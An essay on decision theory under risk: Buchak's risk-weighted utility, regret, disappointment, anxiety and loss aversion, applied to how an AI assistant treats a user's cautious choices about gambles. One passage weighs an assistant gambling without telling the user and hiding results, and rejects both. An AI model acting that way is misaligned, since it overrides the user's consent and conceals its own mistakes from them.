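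Briggs also argues that Rhoda will find decisions harder to simplify. Suppose a frozen yoghurt may be cursed and may come with a topping. An expected-utility maximiser can work out an average value for "cursed" and another for "not cursed", then combine them, or group the possibilities by topping instead and get the same answer. Rhoda can't group them however she likes, because the weight of each outcome depends on its rank among all the others. Buchak shows that she can still group outcomes that are next to each other in the ranking. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so she can group them by curse but not by topping. For an assistant that makes many calculations, this is more an inconvenience than an objection.

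### Is $1 million ever a sure thing?

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a more damaging objection in 2017. Option A guarantees money, but people want money for what it does for their lives, and nobody can guarantee that. Someone who receives the $1 million may still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit. Expected-utility maximisers can ignore this complication by giving the $1 million its average utility across these possibilities. Buchak's theory doesn't allow that shortcut, because combining outcomes changes which of them are worst.

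Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the old utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and r(p) = p², A scores about 0.887 and B about 0.900, so the preference for A disappears. They found no other power of p that produced both Allais preferences at that spread. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers between about 2.05 and 2.9 produced both, but a spread that small requires a person to be almost perfectly certain that life with the million would be better than life without it.

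One of Buchak's two answers is that bell curves are the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so its curve should have a long tail only on the bad side, while the curve for winning nothing should have a long tail only on the good side. If $5 million is also worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, r(p) = p² produces the Allais preferences at spreads of up to 0.17. At that spread, there is about a 0.3% chance that life with the million falls below the halfway point between the two centres. As Buchak says, these figures are speculative, since nobody knows how most people picture the prizes.

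Her other answer is that people take the example at face value and treat $1 million as a certain good. If so, their reasoning is sound and her theory captures it. If they ought to consider the rest of their lives, they have misapplied sound reasoning. This answer saves the principle, but the principle can then justify caution in fewer cases.

The user's coin toss, which wins £150 or loses £100, shows how much other financial risks can affect whether a bet is worth taking. Suppose every pound counts equally for the user and their risk function is r(p) = p². Taken alone, the bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 250 = −£37.50, so the user should refuse it. Now suppose the user's finances for the year are already uncertain, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1,000, independent of the coin toss. Adding the bet barely changes the overall spread and raises the score of the user's whole position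 by about £20, so the user should now take it, even with the same risk function. Buchak's theory therefore supports refusing a gamble that threatens someone's savings much more strongly than it supports refusing this one.

### Two other ways to permit caution

Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) compares Buchak's theory with other ways of allowing for caution. In its main example, a patient values every remaining year of life equally and must choose between losing 2 years for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 18. The risky treatment shortens the patient's life by 1.8 years on average, but choosing the certain loss seems reasonable too.

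Expected utility theory can permit that choice if we let the utility curve reflect the patient's caution as well as their values. The patient then chooses the certain loss if the curve makes losing 18 years more than ten times as bad as losing 2. This approach keeps the independence axiom, so the patient never has Rhoda's reason to refuse free information. It also suits economists, since Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that they use expected utility to explain and predict choices as well as to prescribe them. But the approach can't accommodate the Allais preferences.

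Caution about small bets is also hard to explain with a curve. Suppose the user has a standard curve on which caution stays the same at every level of wealth, and it bends just enough for them to refuse the £150 coin toss. They would then also refuse an even chance of losing £211 or winning any amount, even a billion pounds. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind in 2000. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) treats it as strong evidence that curvature can't fully explain plausible levels of caution, but adds that it is less of a problem than it seems when applied to one person's preferences at one time. A single refusal doesn't show that the user would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth. On Buchak's theory, a user who values each pound equally and has r(0.5) just under 0.4 would also refuse the £150 toss, but would accept an even chance of losing £211 or winning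 a little over £317.

H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley reject both accounts in *What is risk aversion?* They think an ordinary utility curve fails to distinguish attitudes to risk from attitudes to outcomes, and a separate risk function wrongly treats attitudes to risk as unrelated to what people want for its own sake. On their theory, people value chances as well as outcomes, so a 10% chance of losing 18 years of life can be more than a tenth as bad as losing them for certain. In a simplified version, suppose someone with the utilities 0, 1 and 2 adds 0.1 to any option that rules out getting nothing. A then scores 1.1 and B scores 1.09, while C and D stay at 0.11 and 0.20, so the person prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do.

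This changes what an assistant would be overriding. For Buchak, a cautious user has the same ends as a bold one and pursues them differently. For Stefánsson and Bradley, the user cares about the chances themselves, so an assistant that disregards the caution disregards one of the user's ends. Some people may doubt that they care about chances in this way. A driver who gets home safely and finds a wheel almost off has escaped an accident, and it is hard to say whether the risk was bad for the driver or only frightening to discover. Nor does valuing chances remove Rhoda's problem. If the person in the simplified example learns that the ticket is one of the last eleven, A scores 1.1 and B about 1.82, so they too would switch. (Describing outcomes so that they include regret is a related strategy, with difficulties of its own.)

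### Why these defences do not cover loss aversion

Buchak's theory doesn't defend loss aversion, even though it can produce the same refusals. A user who values pounds equally and has r(0.5) = 1/3 will accept an even-odds bet only if the gain is more than twice the loss. So will a user with λ = 2 who has no other distortion. To tell these users apart, we have to describe an offer differently without changing what it yields. Suppose a friend gives each user £100, then offers a coin toss that wins £150 or loses £100. Both refuse the toss and keep the £100. Suppose instead that the friend offers a choice between £100 for certain and a toss for £250 or nothing. The possible results are the same. The risk-weighting user scores the toss at 250 ÷ 3 = £83 and takes the £100 again. The loss-averse user now sees only gains, scores the toss at £125 and takes it.

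Buchak says that her theory, unlike prospect theory, does not treat gains and losses differently. She also agrees with Joyce that it is irrational to overvalue losses from a status quo that shifts with the description of the problem. *On Risk and Rationality* similarly argues that framing can change reference points and that many of the resulting choices aren't rational. Stefánsson and Bradley's theory allows a user to care about the chance of ending up with less than they own today, however the offer is worded, but it doesn't support a preference that changes when only the wording does.

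Buchak's theory can allow someone to overweight a small chance of a prize, but it can't justify using one set of weights for gains and another for losses. If each dollar counts equally, a risk function with r(0.05) = 0.14 and r(0.95) = 0.78 fits the values that Tversky and Kahneman's students put on chances of winning $100, and Buchak's rules allow it. But the $8 they would pay to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100 requires r(0.95) = 0.92, and a single risk function can't have two values at 0.95.

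The Allais choices can come from either source. Joyce argues that a person offered A may start to think of the $1 million as already theirs, so the 1% chance of nothing in B looks like a terrible loss. In a 2003 study that Buchak cites, Oliver gave 38 people a health version of the choices, and 14 showed the Allais pattern. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's explanation, and three mixed the two. Seven people are too few to show how common each reason is, but because their reasons differed, an assistant would need to ask why its user prefers A before it could treat the preference as rational caution.

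## Can regret, disappointment and anxiety justify a cautious choice?

Buchak defends caution as one reasonable way of pursuing what a person wants. A simpler defence is that risk can feel bad, and sensible people take bad feelings into account. Suppose an assistant can get its user £1,000 for certain, or an even chance of £600 or £1,600. The gamble brings in £1,100 on average. But if it would also cause the user a week of worry that they would pay £120 to avoid, it is worth only £980 to them, so the sure £1,000 is better. Expected utility theory allows this choice without modification, provided that the worry counts as part of the outcome.

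Economists have developed theories of all three feelings. Regret comes from comparing a result with what another option would have given, and disappointment from comparing it with what the person expected. Anxiety comes earlier, while the person is waiting for the result. To keep the sums simple, we assume that every pound counts equally for this user and that they have no reason to avoid risk other than these feelings.

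### Regret depends on what the person finds out

Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that expected utility theory may only appear to fail, because money alone doesn't fully describe what a person gets. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may feel a loss that their bank balance doesn't show. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In their version, the value of getting x after turning down y is

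m(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

Here c(x) is how good x would be if the person had received it without choosing it. The function R subtracts something for regret if y would have been better, and can add something for rejoicing if y would have been worse. The person picks the option with the higher average m.

Suppose the user feels 60 pence worth of regret for every pound they miss, and no rejoicing. If they gamble and get £600, they have missed £400, so the result is worth 600 − 240 = £360 to them. The average of £360 and £1,600 is £980, so the gamble is worth less to them than the sure sum.

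But if the user will find out how the gamble would have turned out, they can regret taking the sure sum too. Half the time they will have missed £600, which reduces the value of the £1,000 to £640, so the sure sum is worth only £820 on average. Regret is now a reason to take the gamble. A different rate of regret wouldn't reverse this, because missing £600 is worse than missing £400. Likewise, fear of regret is a good reason to refuse the coin toss that wins £150 or loses £100 only if the user won't learn how the coin would have landed.

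*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) revisits an experiment in which 76 Amsterdam students made choices under three feedback conditions. The original researchers proposed that people try to minimise regret, which can make them cautious or bold depending on the situation.

Regret theory also allows preferences to run in a circle. Suppose three results of a draw are equally likely.

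| Option | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £200 | £300 |
| B | £200 | £300 | £100 |
| C | £300 | £100 | £200 |

Someone who chooses A over B may miss out on £100 on either of two results, while someone who chooses B may miss out on £200 on one. If one large regret hurts more than two regrets of half the size, A is better than B. The same reasoning makes B better than C, and C better than A, although all three options offer the same prizes at the same odds. These preferences violate transitivity, and the usual worry is that a trader could charge such a person a small fee for each swap, for ever. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended regret theory to choices among more than two options and showed that, under this extension, a person with circular preferences doesn't keep swapping endlessly or lose everything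 to the trader.

### Disappointment and anxiety

Bell published a theory of disappointment in 1985, and Loomes and Sugden followed with theirs in 1986. The comparison is now with the person's own expectations:

value of getting x = c(x) + D(c(x) − c̄)

Here c̄ is the average of c over the option's possible outcomes, and D subtracts an amount for disappointment or adds one for elation. A sure £1,000 can't disappoint. The gamble leaves the user either £500 below their expectation or £500 above it. If disappointment and elation were equally strong, they would cancel out. The sure sum is the better option only if each pound of disappointment subtracts at least 40 pence more than each pound of elation adds, since 0.5 × 500 × 0.40 = £100.

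Some evidence suggests that people make both kinds of comparison. In the two experiments in *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), surprising results had more emotional impact than expected ones, and any result was less pleasant when the result that didn't happen was better. Disappointment could also help explain the Allais choices, because winning nothing is a nasty surprise when you had a 99% chance of a prize.

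Andrew Caplin and John Leahy added anticipatory feelings to expected utility theory in 2001. They treated a person's state of mind before the result as something the person cares about, along with the result itself. In its simplest form, the idea is

value of an option = average value of its results + value of the feelings while waiting

The second term depends on what the person believes during the wait. They feel regret and disappointment only if the gamble turns out badly, but they worry beforehand whatever the outcome, so the whole £120 comes off the £1,100.

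In a review, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people with generalised anxiety disorder are more risk-averse than others but no more loss-averse. An assistant that looked only at loss aversion (λ) could therefore miss an anxious user's main reason for caution.

### Changing the feeling instead of the choice

Suppose the assistant can handle the gamble in a way that cuts the worry from £120 to £30. The gamble is then worth £1,070, and the user should take it. The assistant might choose a version that pays out tomorrow instead of next week, or show the user that £600 would still cover this month's bills. It might agree to send one message at the end instead of hourly updates. Any change that brings the worry below £100 is enough. If the assistant treats the user's anxiety as fixed and takes the sure sum, the user misses out on £70 of benefit.

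The easiest way for the assistant to prevent worry is to gamble without telling the user. This option scores highest on the formula because it raises the gamble's value to the full £1,100. But the user might have wanted to refuse, or might be about to sign a lease on the assumption that £1,000 is coming.

Doctors face the same temptation when a diagnosis is uncertain. Cox and Fritz (2025), in *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, argue that worry can prompt people to do something useful, though it can be harmful when it is excessive or concerns things the patient can't control. Even then, the other benefits of disclosure may outweigh the harm, and patients often want openness even though it worries them. Cox and Fritz admit that it's hard to predict how a particular patient will react, and advise doctors to check that they aren't projecting their own values.

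For the gamble, this suggests asking whether the user could act on the information. While they can still withdraw, hedge or change their spending plans, they need to know about the risk. Once nothing can change the result, waiting until the end to tell them does them little harm, especially if they chose this. An investor who tends to sell in a panic may have good reason to ask for fewer updates.

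Hiding results to prevent regret is harder to justify. If the user takes the sure £1,000, not learning what the gamble would have paid spares them regret equivalent to £180 on average. But the user needs to see the results of gambles they turned down to judge whether the assistant chooses well, and an assistant that never reported them would conceal its own mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to leave these results out of routine messages and keep a full record that the user can open.

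### Does counting feelings excuse every choice?

If feelings count as part of outcomes, expected utility theory may no longer rule out any set of choices. Once regret counts, getting £100 after turning down £200 is a different outcome from getting £100 after turning down £300. In the circular preferences above, option A is therefore a different option when the alternative is B than when it is C, so the person has not contradicted themselves. With enough ingenuity, we could find a difference like this to make any set of choices consistent.

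The philosopher John Broome answered this charge in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. On his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Regret is unpleasant, so it is rational to prefer £600 without regret to £600 with it. But it isn't rational to prefer £600 won on heads to £600 won on tails if nothing else differs, so someone whose choices make sense only if those outcomes are treated as different is still making a mistake.

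Broome's rule lets some preferences count as irrational under the theory again, but only after someone has decided which differences are worth caring about. Thoma points out that calling people irrational for caring about features of a gamble for their own sake requires a more substantive notion of rationality. An assistant that overrode a user on those grounds would be correcting the user's ends, even if it hoped to correct only their choice of means.

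Pettigrew is more permissive and, according to Thoma, defends describing outcomes in as much detail as the person's concerns require, even if that means including the gamble that led to them. "£600" and "£600 after giving up a certain £1,000" can then have different utilities, so expected utility theory needs no new formula. Buchak holds that many of these attitudes are about how to pursue one's goals, so including them in the outcomes misdescribes them.

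Both views can take into account the user's week of worry, which is as much an event in their life as a week of toothache. They differ over a user who would feel no worry, disappointment or regret and would still take the £1,000. An assistant can therefore ask whether the user would still want the sure sum if avoiding the worry were worth only £30 to them. If so, worry can't be the whole explanation.

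An assistant can't determine whether a cautious choice is justified by adding feelings to its model of a person until the model fits their choices, because people with different values can make the same choices. But feelings are easier to check than most hidden values, because we can ask people what they expect to feel and later ask what they felt.

### How well people predict their feelings

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, compared people's predicted and actual feelings about small bets. In their second experiment, they gave 51 students $5 each and tossed a coin to decide whether each student won another $5 or lost $3. Beforehand, the students predicted that losing $3 would affect their mood more than winning $5. Those who lost were happier than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later. Those who won felt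 about as happy as they had expected. In a separate group offered similar bets, 16 of 21 people were unwilling to risk losing $3 to win $5.

The losers' thoughts suggest why. Before the toss, the students mostly expected to think about their disappointment if they lost, but afterwards the losers thought more about the $2 they still had. Kermer and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how easily they will explain away a loss. Their earlier experiment, a card game with 54 participants, had a similar result. People who had watched the game expected a $4 loss to hurt more than a $4 win would please, but the players who lost $4 were about as happy as those who won it.

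If the user refuses the £150 coin toss only because they dread how losing £100 would feel, these results suggest they may be overestimating how bad it would be. But the results don't show that losing £100 of one's own money would hurt as little as the losses in the coin experiment, because every student in it left with more money than they had brought.

In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) found a similar error in how people predict regret. Passengers overestimated how much more regret they would feel if they just missed a train than if they missed it by a wide margin. Students made the same mistake about nearly winning a contest. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people who make sacrifices to avoid regret may not need that protection.

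However, the contest came with a consolation prize, which may have softened the loss. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, ran a similar contest without one. Students made two different rankings of household products by price and bet on one for a chance to win $10. Some learned that their other ranking had been right, and others only imagined learning this. Those who experienced the near miss reported 146 points of regret on a scale from 0 to 225, compared with 104 for those who imagined it. In a card game afterwards, 78% of those who had experienced it declined a further risk, compared with 33% of those who had imagined it.

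The result is weaker than it looks because Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 of the 30 students who had experienced the near miss, for doubting that the games were genuine. Those 12 reported only 95 points of regret. Including them would lower the average to about 125 and roughly halve the gap.

The direction of the error also varies across other studies. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (2007), people overpredicted the regret they would feel after a failed negotiation but slightly underpredicted the regret they would feel after receiving coursework marks. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (2022) found that people overpredicted both their pleasure when someone accepted their offer (by 0.60 points) and their displeasure when someone rejected it (by 0.49 points). *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?* (2020) found no consistent error in students' predictions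 of how they would feel while studying.

Part of the error may come from the questions researchers ask. Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert reply in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues left out contrary studies and miscoded others. The mismatch between questions doesn't easily account for the coin experiment, because this mismatch should have inflated the predictions about winning too.

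Because the evidence is so mixed, an assistant shouldn't discount every feared regret by the same amount. It could instead record how its user expected to feel and how they later reported feeling. But even asking users what they expect to feel may influence their choice. In the first study of *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025), anticipating regret made people more cautious and more satisfied with the results.

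### Regret when a machine decides

Regret is usually about one's own choices. If an assistant chooses, the user might instead blame it and feel disappointed, or regret having trusted it. Stachowicz and Idzikowska (2026), in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, asked 212 people to imagine buying plane tickets, a winter jacket and shares after getting advice from an AI system or a human expert. Every purchase turned out badly. The source of the advice had no overall effect on regret or disappointment, and no significant effect among people who had followed bad advice. But answers to the questions meant to measure each feeling agreed poorly with one another, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

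Other studies give little reason to expect that handing over a decision will remove regret. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged someone who had followed selfish advice, and they held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one (average scores of 35.7 and 37.8). *Would I regret being different?* (2025) used stories about an employee, and people expressed regret more often when the employee had relied on AI than when they had relied on an expert.

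Persuading a reluctant user to gamble may increase their regret if the result is bad. *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame* (Neuroscience News, 2025) reports a study in which people blamed themselves more after following bad advice against their own judgement than after making a bad decision alone. If AI advice has the same effect, a £600 result will probably hurt more when an assistant talked the user into the gamble than when the gamble was the user's own idea.

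Users can also regret a decision that turned out well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and change files, for five everyday tasks. The students regretted letting it act when it did things without showing them first, even if they rated the result a success. They reacted most strongly when it emailed a professor. On scales from 1 to 5, their trust fell to 3.10 and their wish for it to ask first reached 4.65. They didn't react the same way when it checked an assignment before submission, although the stakes were higher, perhaps because they could check the agent's work. If this applies to money, a user might regret a gamble they never approved, even if it paid £1,600. Loomes and Sugden's formula leaves out that regret because it compares only what the options pay.

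## Are loss aversion and probability weighting values or mistakes?

Some users will refuse the coin toss that wins £150 or loses £100 even though they don't expect to feel regret, disappointment or worry. If every pound counts equally for them, they are probably either giving the loss extra weight because it is a loss or weighting the two results differently from their probabilities. An assistant should judge these two habits separately, because a user can be wrong about a coin's odds, but no fact about the coin determines how much losing £100 should matter.

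### How strong is loss aversion?

At the average λ of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found, a user who takes the odds at face value scores the toss at 75 − 97.75 = −£22.75 and refuses it. But the estimates behind that average vary widely. In the 2021 draft of their paper, the middle half of the 607 estimates ran from 1.34 to 2.375, with extremes of 0.04 and 23.46, and about 94% were above 1. This user refuses the toss at any λ above 1.5, so even estimates within the middle half can lead to opposite choices.

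Each estimate also summarises a whole group, and a few very loss-averse people can raise the group's mean. In the 85 cases with both a mean and a median, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. An assistant that started from a group's mean would probably overestimate the loss aversion of most of its users.

Other ways of pooling the evidence give lower figures. Walasek and colleagues (2018) fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles and got an average of 1.31, at which the user would take the toss. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from studies of how shoppers choose brands. Brown and colleagues checked whether journals favour high estimates and found that unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

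Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. Collins, in *The case against loss aversion*, discusses a review by David Gal and Derek Rucker, who concluded that losses, on balance, have no more impact than gains. Their review covers different evidence from that of Brown and colleagues, who included only papers that estimated λ, mostly from choices about money, and left out studies that merely compared buying and selling prices. Gal and Rucker's conclusion is about losses in general, so a particular user could still be strongly loss-averse.

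Other sceptics argue that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* replies that these sceptics use a definition from 1979 that can confuse loss aversion with probability weighting. Suppose someone values gains and losses equally (λ = 1) but gives an even chance of winning a weight of 0.42 and an even chance of losing a weight of 0.45, which were typical weights among Tversky and Kahneman's students. They would score a toss for £100 either way at 42 − 45 = −£3 and refuse it, and the old definition would classify them as loss-averse. It could also miss loss aversion in someone who gave more weight to the chance of winning. The evidence is good enough for an assistant to expect some loss aversion, but not to assume that λ explains any particular refusal.

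### When a loss really is worse

Losing £100 can do more harm than winning £150 does good. Suppose the user will soon need the £100 for rent, and a missed payment brings a £60 fee. Losing the toss then costs £160, so the bet's expected value is 75 − 80 = −£5. People sign leases, book trips and make promises based on the money they already have, so a shortfall can do harm that no windfall makes up for. A user who would pay £60 to avoid the misery of losing has as good a reason to refuse the bet as one who faces the fee, provided they have predicted the misery correctly.

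These reasons don't explain every case. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first, then asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. The sellers are very unlikely to have already built plans around their mugs.

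*An Index of Loss Aversion* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2005) divides a person's attitude to risk into basic utility, probability weighting and loss aversion. It measures loss aversion by how much steeper the person's value curve is just below the reference point than just above it. The curve may bend because the person has genuine reasons to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, which is intrinsic loss aversion. It may also bend because a description has made one result look like a loss. The index, λ, measures the whole bend, so an assistant can't tell from λ = 2 how much of it is intrinsic.

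Rewording the offer can help separate a user's values from the effect of the wording. Suppose a user with £20,000 is offered a coin toss that could lose them £100. When the assistant talks about winning and losing, the user wants a prize of at least £200. When it instead offers a choice between £20,000 for certain and an even chance of £19,900 or a higher balance, the user accepts any prize above £130. If the second answer reflects the user's own values, their intrinsic λ is 1.3, and the talk of winning and losing raised it to 2. The £150 toss then scores 75 − 65 = +£10, so the assistant should take it.

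A list of balances might reveal the user's values, but it might also distract them from the rent. Similarly, Infante and colleagues argue that the students' seemingly inconsistent valuations of the mug don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Thoma also objects that assuming a person's values never depend on the frame restricts what ends that person may have. And a refusal that persists after rewording isn't necessarily loss aversion, since the risk-weighting that Buchak defends would persist too.

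### If we don't know whether the feelings count

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, work out what follows from each view of loss aversion without choosing between them. In words, their measure of a person's welfare is

welfare = ordinary utility + π × gain-loss utility

Gain-loss utility is what a person adds or subtracts for ending up above or below the reference point. It always affects what they choose, but it affects their welfare only if it reflects something they really value (π = 1) rather than a bias (π = 0). Reck and Seibold's model contains no risk, but we can apply the same idea to the coin toss. The toss is worth £25 on average, and for a user with λ = 2, the extra weight on the loss subtracts 0.5 × £100 = £50. Taking the toss therefore changes the user's welfare by 25 − 50π, which is +£25 if the extra weight is a bias and −£25 if it reflects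 something they value.

Other decisions don't depend on π in this way. Reck and Seibold studied when German workers retire. Many stop work exactly at the Normal Retirement Age, which the pension system presents as standard, and the pension's financial terms don't explain why. They infer that workers use this age as a reference point and treat retiring later as a loss of leisure. Reck and Seibold then compare two ways to encourage later retirement.

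| Policy | If gain-loss utility counts (π = 1) | If it is a bias (π = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the Normal Retirement Age by a year | Workers gain, because they compare their leisure with a lower standard | Workers gain, because fewer of them retire earlier than is best for them |
| Pay a larger pension to those who work past it | A moderate bonus can help public finances, but a large one distorts choices and lowers welfare | A large bonus can be justified, because it offsets the bias |

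So someone can support the first policy in the table without knowing whether loss aversion is a bias, but they have to decide whether it is before they can know how large the bonus should be.

This agreement depends on how people compare outcomes with the reference point. In the simplest model, only losses of leisure matter, and a later standard age is always better. Reck and Seibold don't recommend setting the age as high as possible, though. Workers may also have a reference point for what they can afford to spend, and if it is strong enough, raising the age eventually does harm. Governments also often cut benefits when they raise the age, which can leave the average worker worse off even if society gains. The published paper therefore finds benefits only from small increases from the current retirement age.

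The right choice on the £150 toss depends on π, so accepting it is more like paying the bonus than raising the age. An assistant could look for options that are good on both views, such as the same toss with a £220 prize. At λ = 2, that scores +£10 if the extra weight counts and +£60 if it doesn't. But the assistant can't always find such an option, and it can't work out π from the user's choices, because they would be the same whether or not the extra weight counts.

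### Wrong odds and unequal weights

Probability weighting is easier to correct when it comes from a false belief. Suppose a user will pay £12 to insure against a 5% chance of a £100 repair bill, an average loss of £5. If they think the chance is 12%, their offer makes sense, and the assistant can tell them the chance is actually 5%. If they then offer £5, the assistant has corrected a mistake without changing what they value.

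Telling people that a chance is 5% won't help if they already know it. Infante and colleagues make this point about a version of the Allais choices in which many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing. Prospect theory explains the pattern by giving more weight to the step from 99% to 100% than to the step from 10% to 11%. These people choose as if they had the odds wrong, but that is poor evidence that they do, because the experimenters state the odds in the question and anyone who has just read "1%" can repeat it.

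The knowledgeable user may be giving the repair bill extra weight on purpose, because they would rather give up £7 on average than risk the worst result. Buchak's theory allows this kind of caution, but not separate sets of weights for gains and losses. The assistant can ask why they want the insurance. If they say something like "I know it's poor value, but I can't face a surprise bill this month", it has a reason to buy the policy.

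People can also know a probability without having much sense of how large it is. Suppose the assistant restates a 5% yearly chance of a repair as "about one repair in twenty years", and the user's offer falls from £12 to £7. The user may now understand the risk better, or the new wording may only have made it seem remote. The assistant faces the same difficulty as with the mug, because two accurate descriptions have produced different choices.

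A user who knows the coin is fair and still refuses the toss may be loss-averse or may be giving the worse result more weight. The assistant needs some other test of whether either is a mistake.

### What would show that a choice is a mistake?

Economists who want to help people without dictating their values have looked for such tests. In work published in 2007 and 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel separated the options a person chooses between from the conditions in which they choose, such as the wording of an offer. Infante and colleagues explain that Bernheim and Rangel's rule is to follow a person's preference between two options if it stays the same across those conditions, and otherwise to give no ranking.

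The user who wants a prize of at least £200 in one wording and £130 in the other would refuse a toss with a £120 prize and take one with a £220 prize either way, so under the rule the assistant does the same. The rule doesn't cover a £150 prize, but the assistant still has to act, because letting the offer lapse has the same result as refusing it.

Bernheim and Rangel suggested narrowing the gap by setting aside choices people made when they couldn't pay attention, process the information or carry out their plans. If the user had demanded £200 while distracted by a phone call, the assistant could ignore that answer and use £130. But if the user was equally attentive both times, this doesn't help the assistant choose between the two answers. Bernheim later moved away from some of the positions in this earlier work in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*.

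Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, require independent evidence that a person misunderstood the options before a choice is called a mistake. Otherwise an economist could assume that rational people maximise expected utility and then count any other choice as proof of error, which is circular. An assistant could ask a user who refuses a bet what they would have left after each result, how likely each one is and when they would have to pay. If the user believes that losing would cost £100 plus a fee that doesn't exist, the assistant can correct that and ask again. If every answer is right, it has no grounds for calling the refusal a mistake, even if the user's choices perfectly fit a model in which losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2).

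This requirement protects users from an assistant that is too confident in its theory, but it may also leave some real mistakes uncorrected. A user can answer every factual question correctly and still react to the word "lose" in a way they would reject on reflection. The requirement also leaves unclear how much a user has to understand. Someone who knows that they could lose £100 may not have noticed that this is only 0.5% of their savings. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a misunderstanding or just a different way of thinking about the bet.

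Infante and colleagues object more fundamentally to the search for the choice a person would have made without errors. They argue that it imagines an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent. In their example, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't make one option better overall, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent one without any error of reasoning. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for an adviser to discover.

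Similarly, a user with perfect knowledge of their finances and the coin might still lean towards refusing the toss when they think about losing £100 and towards accepting it when they compare balances. People can still make mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for exactly the same energy supply has probably made one, because price ranks the options however the customer sees them. Likewise, if two bookmakers offer the £150 toss on identical terms except that one charges £2, the assistant can safely avoid the charge. But there is no comparable way to rank the toss against keeping the money.

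*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea of corrected preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of to an inner agent that reasons perfectly. This answers the complaint about psychology. But the user's attitudes to the £150 toss would fit together if they refused it in both wordings or took it in both, so consistency alone doesn't favour either choice.

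Infante and colleagues do accept that constructing consistent preferences for someone can be useful, as long as nobody mistakes them for the person's true preferences. A doctor who must act on a patient's conflicting answers can build a consistent model from them, just as an economist studying unemployment has to assign one address to someone with two homes. An assistant could similarly adopt £165, halfway between the user's two thresholds, and refuse the £150 toss. It should then tell the user that this is its own working rule, not what they "really" want. If the user is available, the assistant can instead show them both answers and ask which to follow.

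## Do people stand by their risky choices when shown the inconsistency?

If an assistant shows a user two conflicting answers and asks which to follow, the reply may also reveal whether one of them was a mistake. When Leonard Savage first saw the Allais choices, he picked a pair that violated his own theory. After thinking it over, he reversed one preference and wrote that he had corrected an error. But his correction doesn't show that anyone else would do the same. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden argue in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that it doesn't entitle behavioural scientists to identify other people's errors. To learn about other people, researchers have to show them the conflict and see what they do.

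### Arguing with people about independence

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon asked business executives to make choices that tested five principles of decision theory. They read arguments for and against the principles, discussed them with him for about half an hour and could then change their choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most choices agreed with the principles either at the start or after the discussion. That majority includes choices that agreed from the start, and later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives who changed their minds.

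In their 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky replaced the free discussion with set arguments. Their first experiment had only 29 participants, who made hypothetical choices, and few revised them. In the second, participants read arguments for both sides of an Allais problem before choosing. The participants found the argument against independence more convincing, but most then chose as expected utility theory requires. People's approval of a principle therefore does not reliably predict whether they will follow it.

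Accepting independence can lead someone to take either more or less risk. A person who prefers A to B and D to C can become consistent by switching from A to the riskier B, or from D to the safer C.

### Letting people choose the rule first

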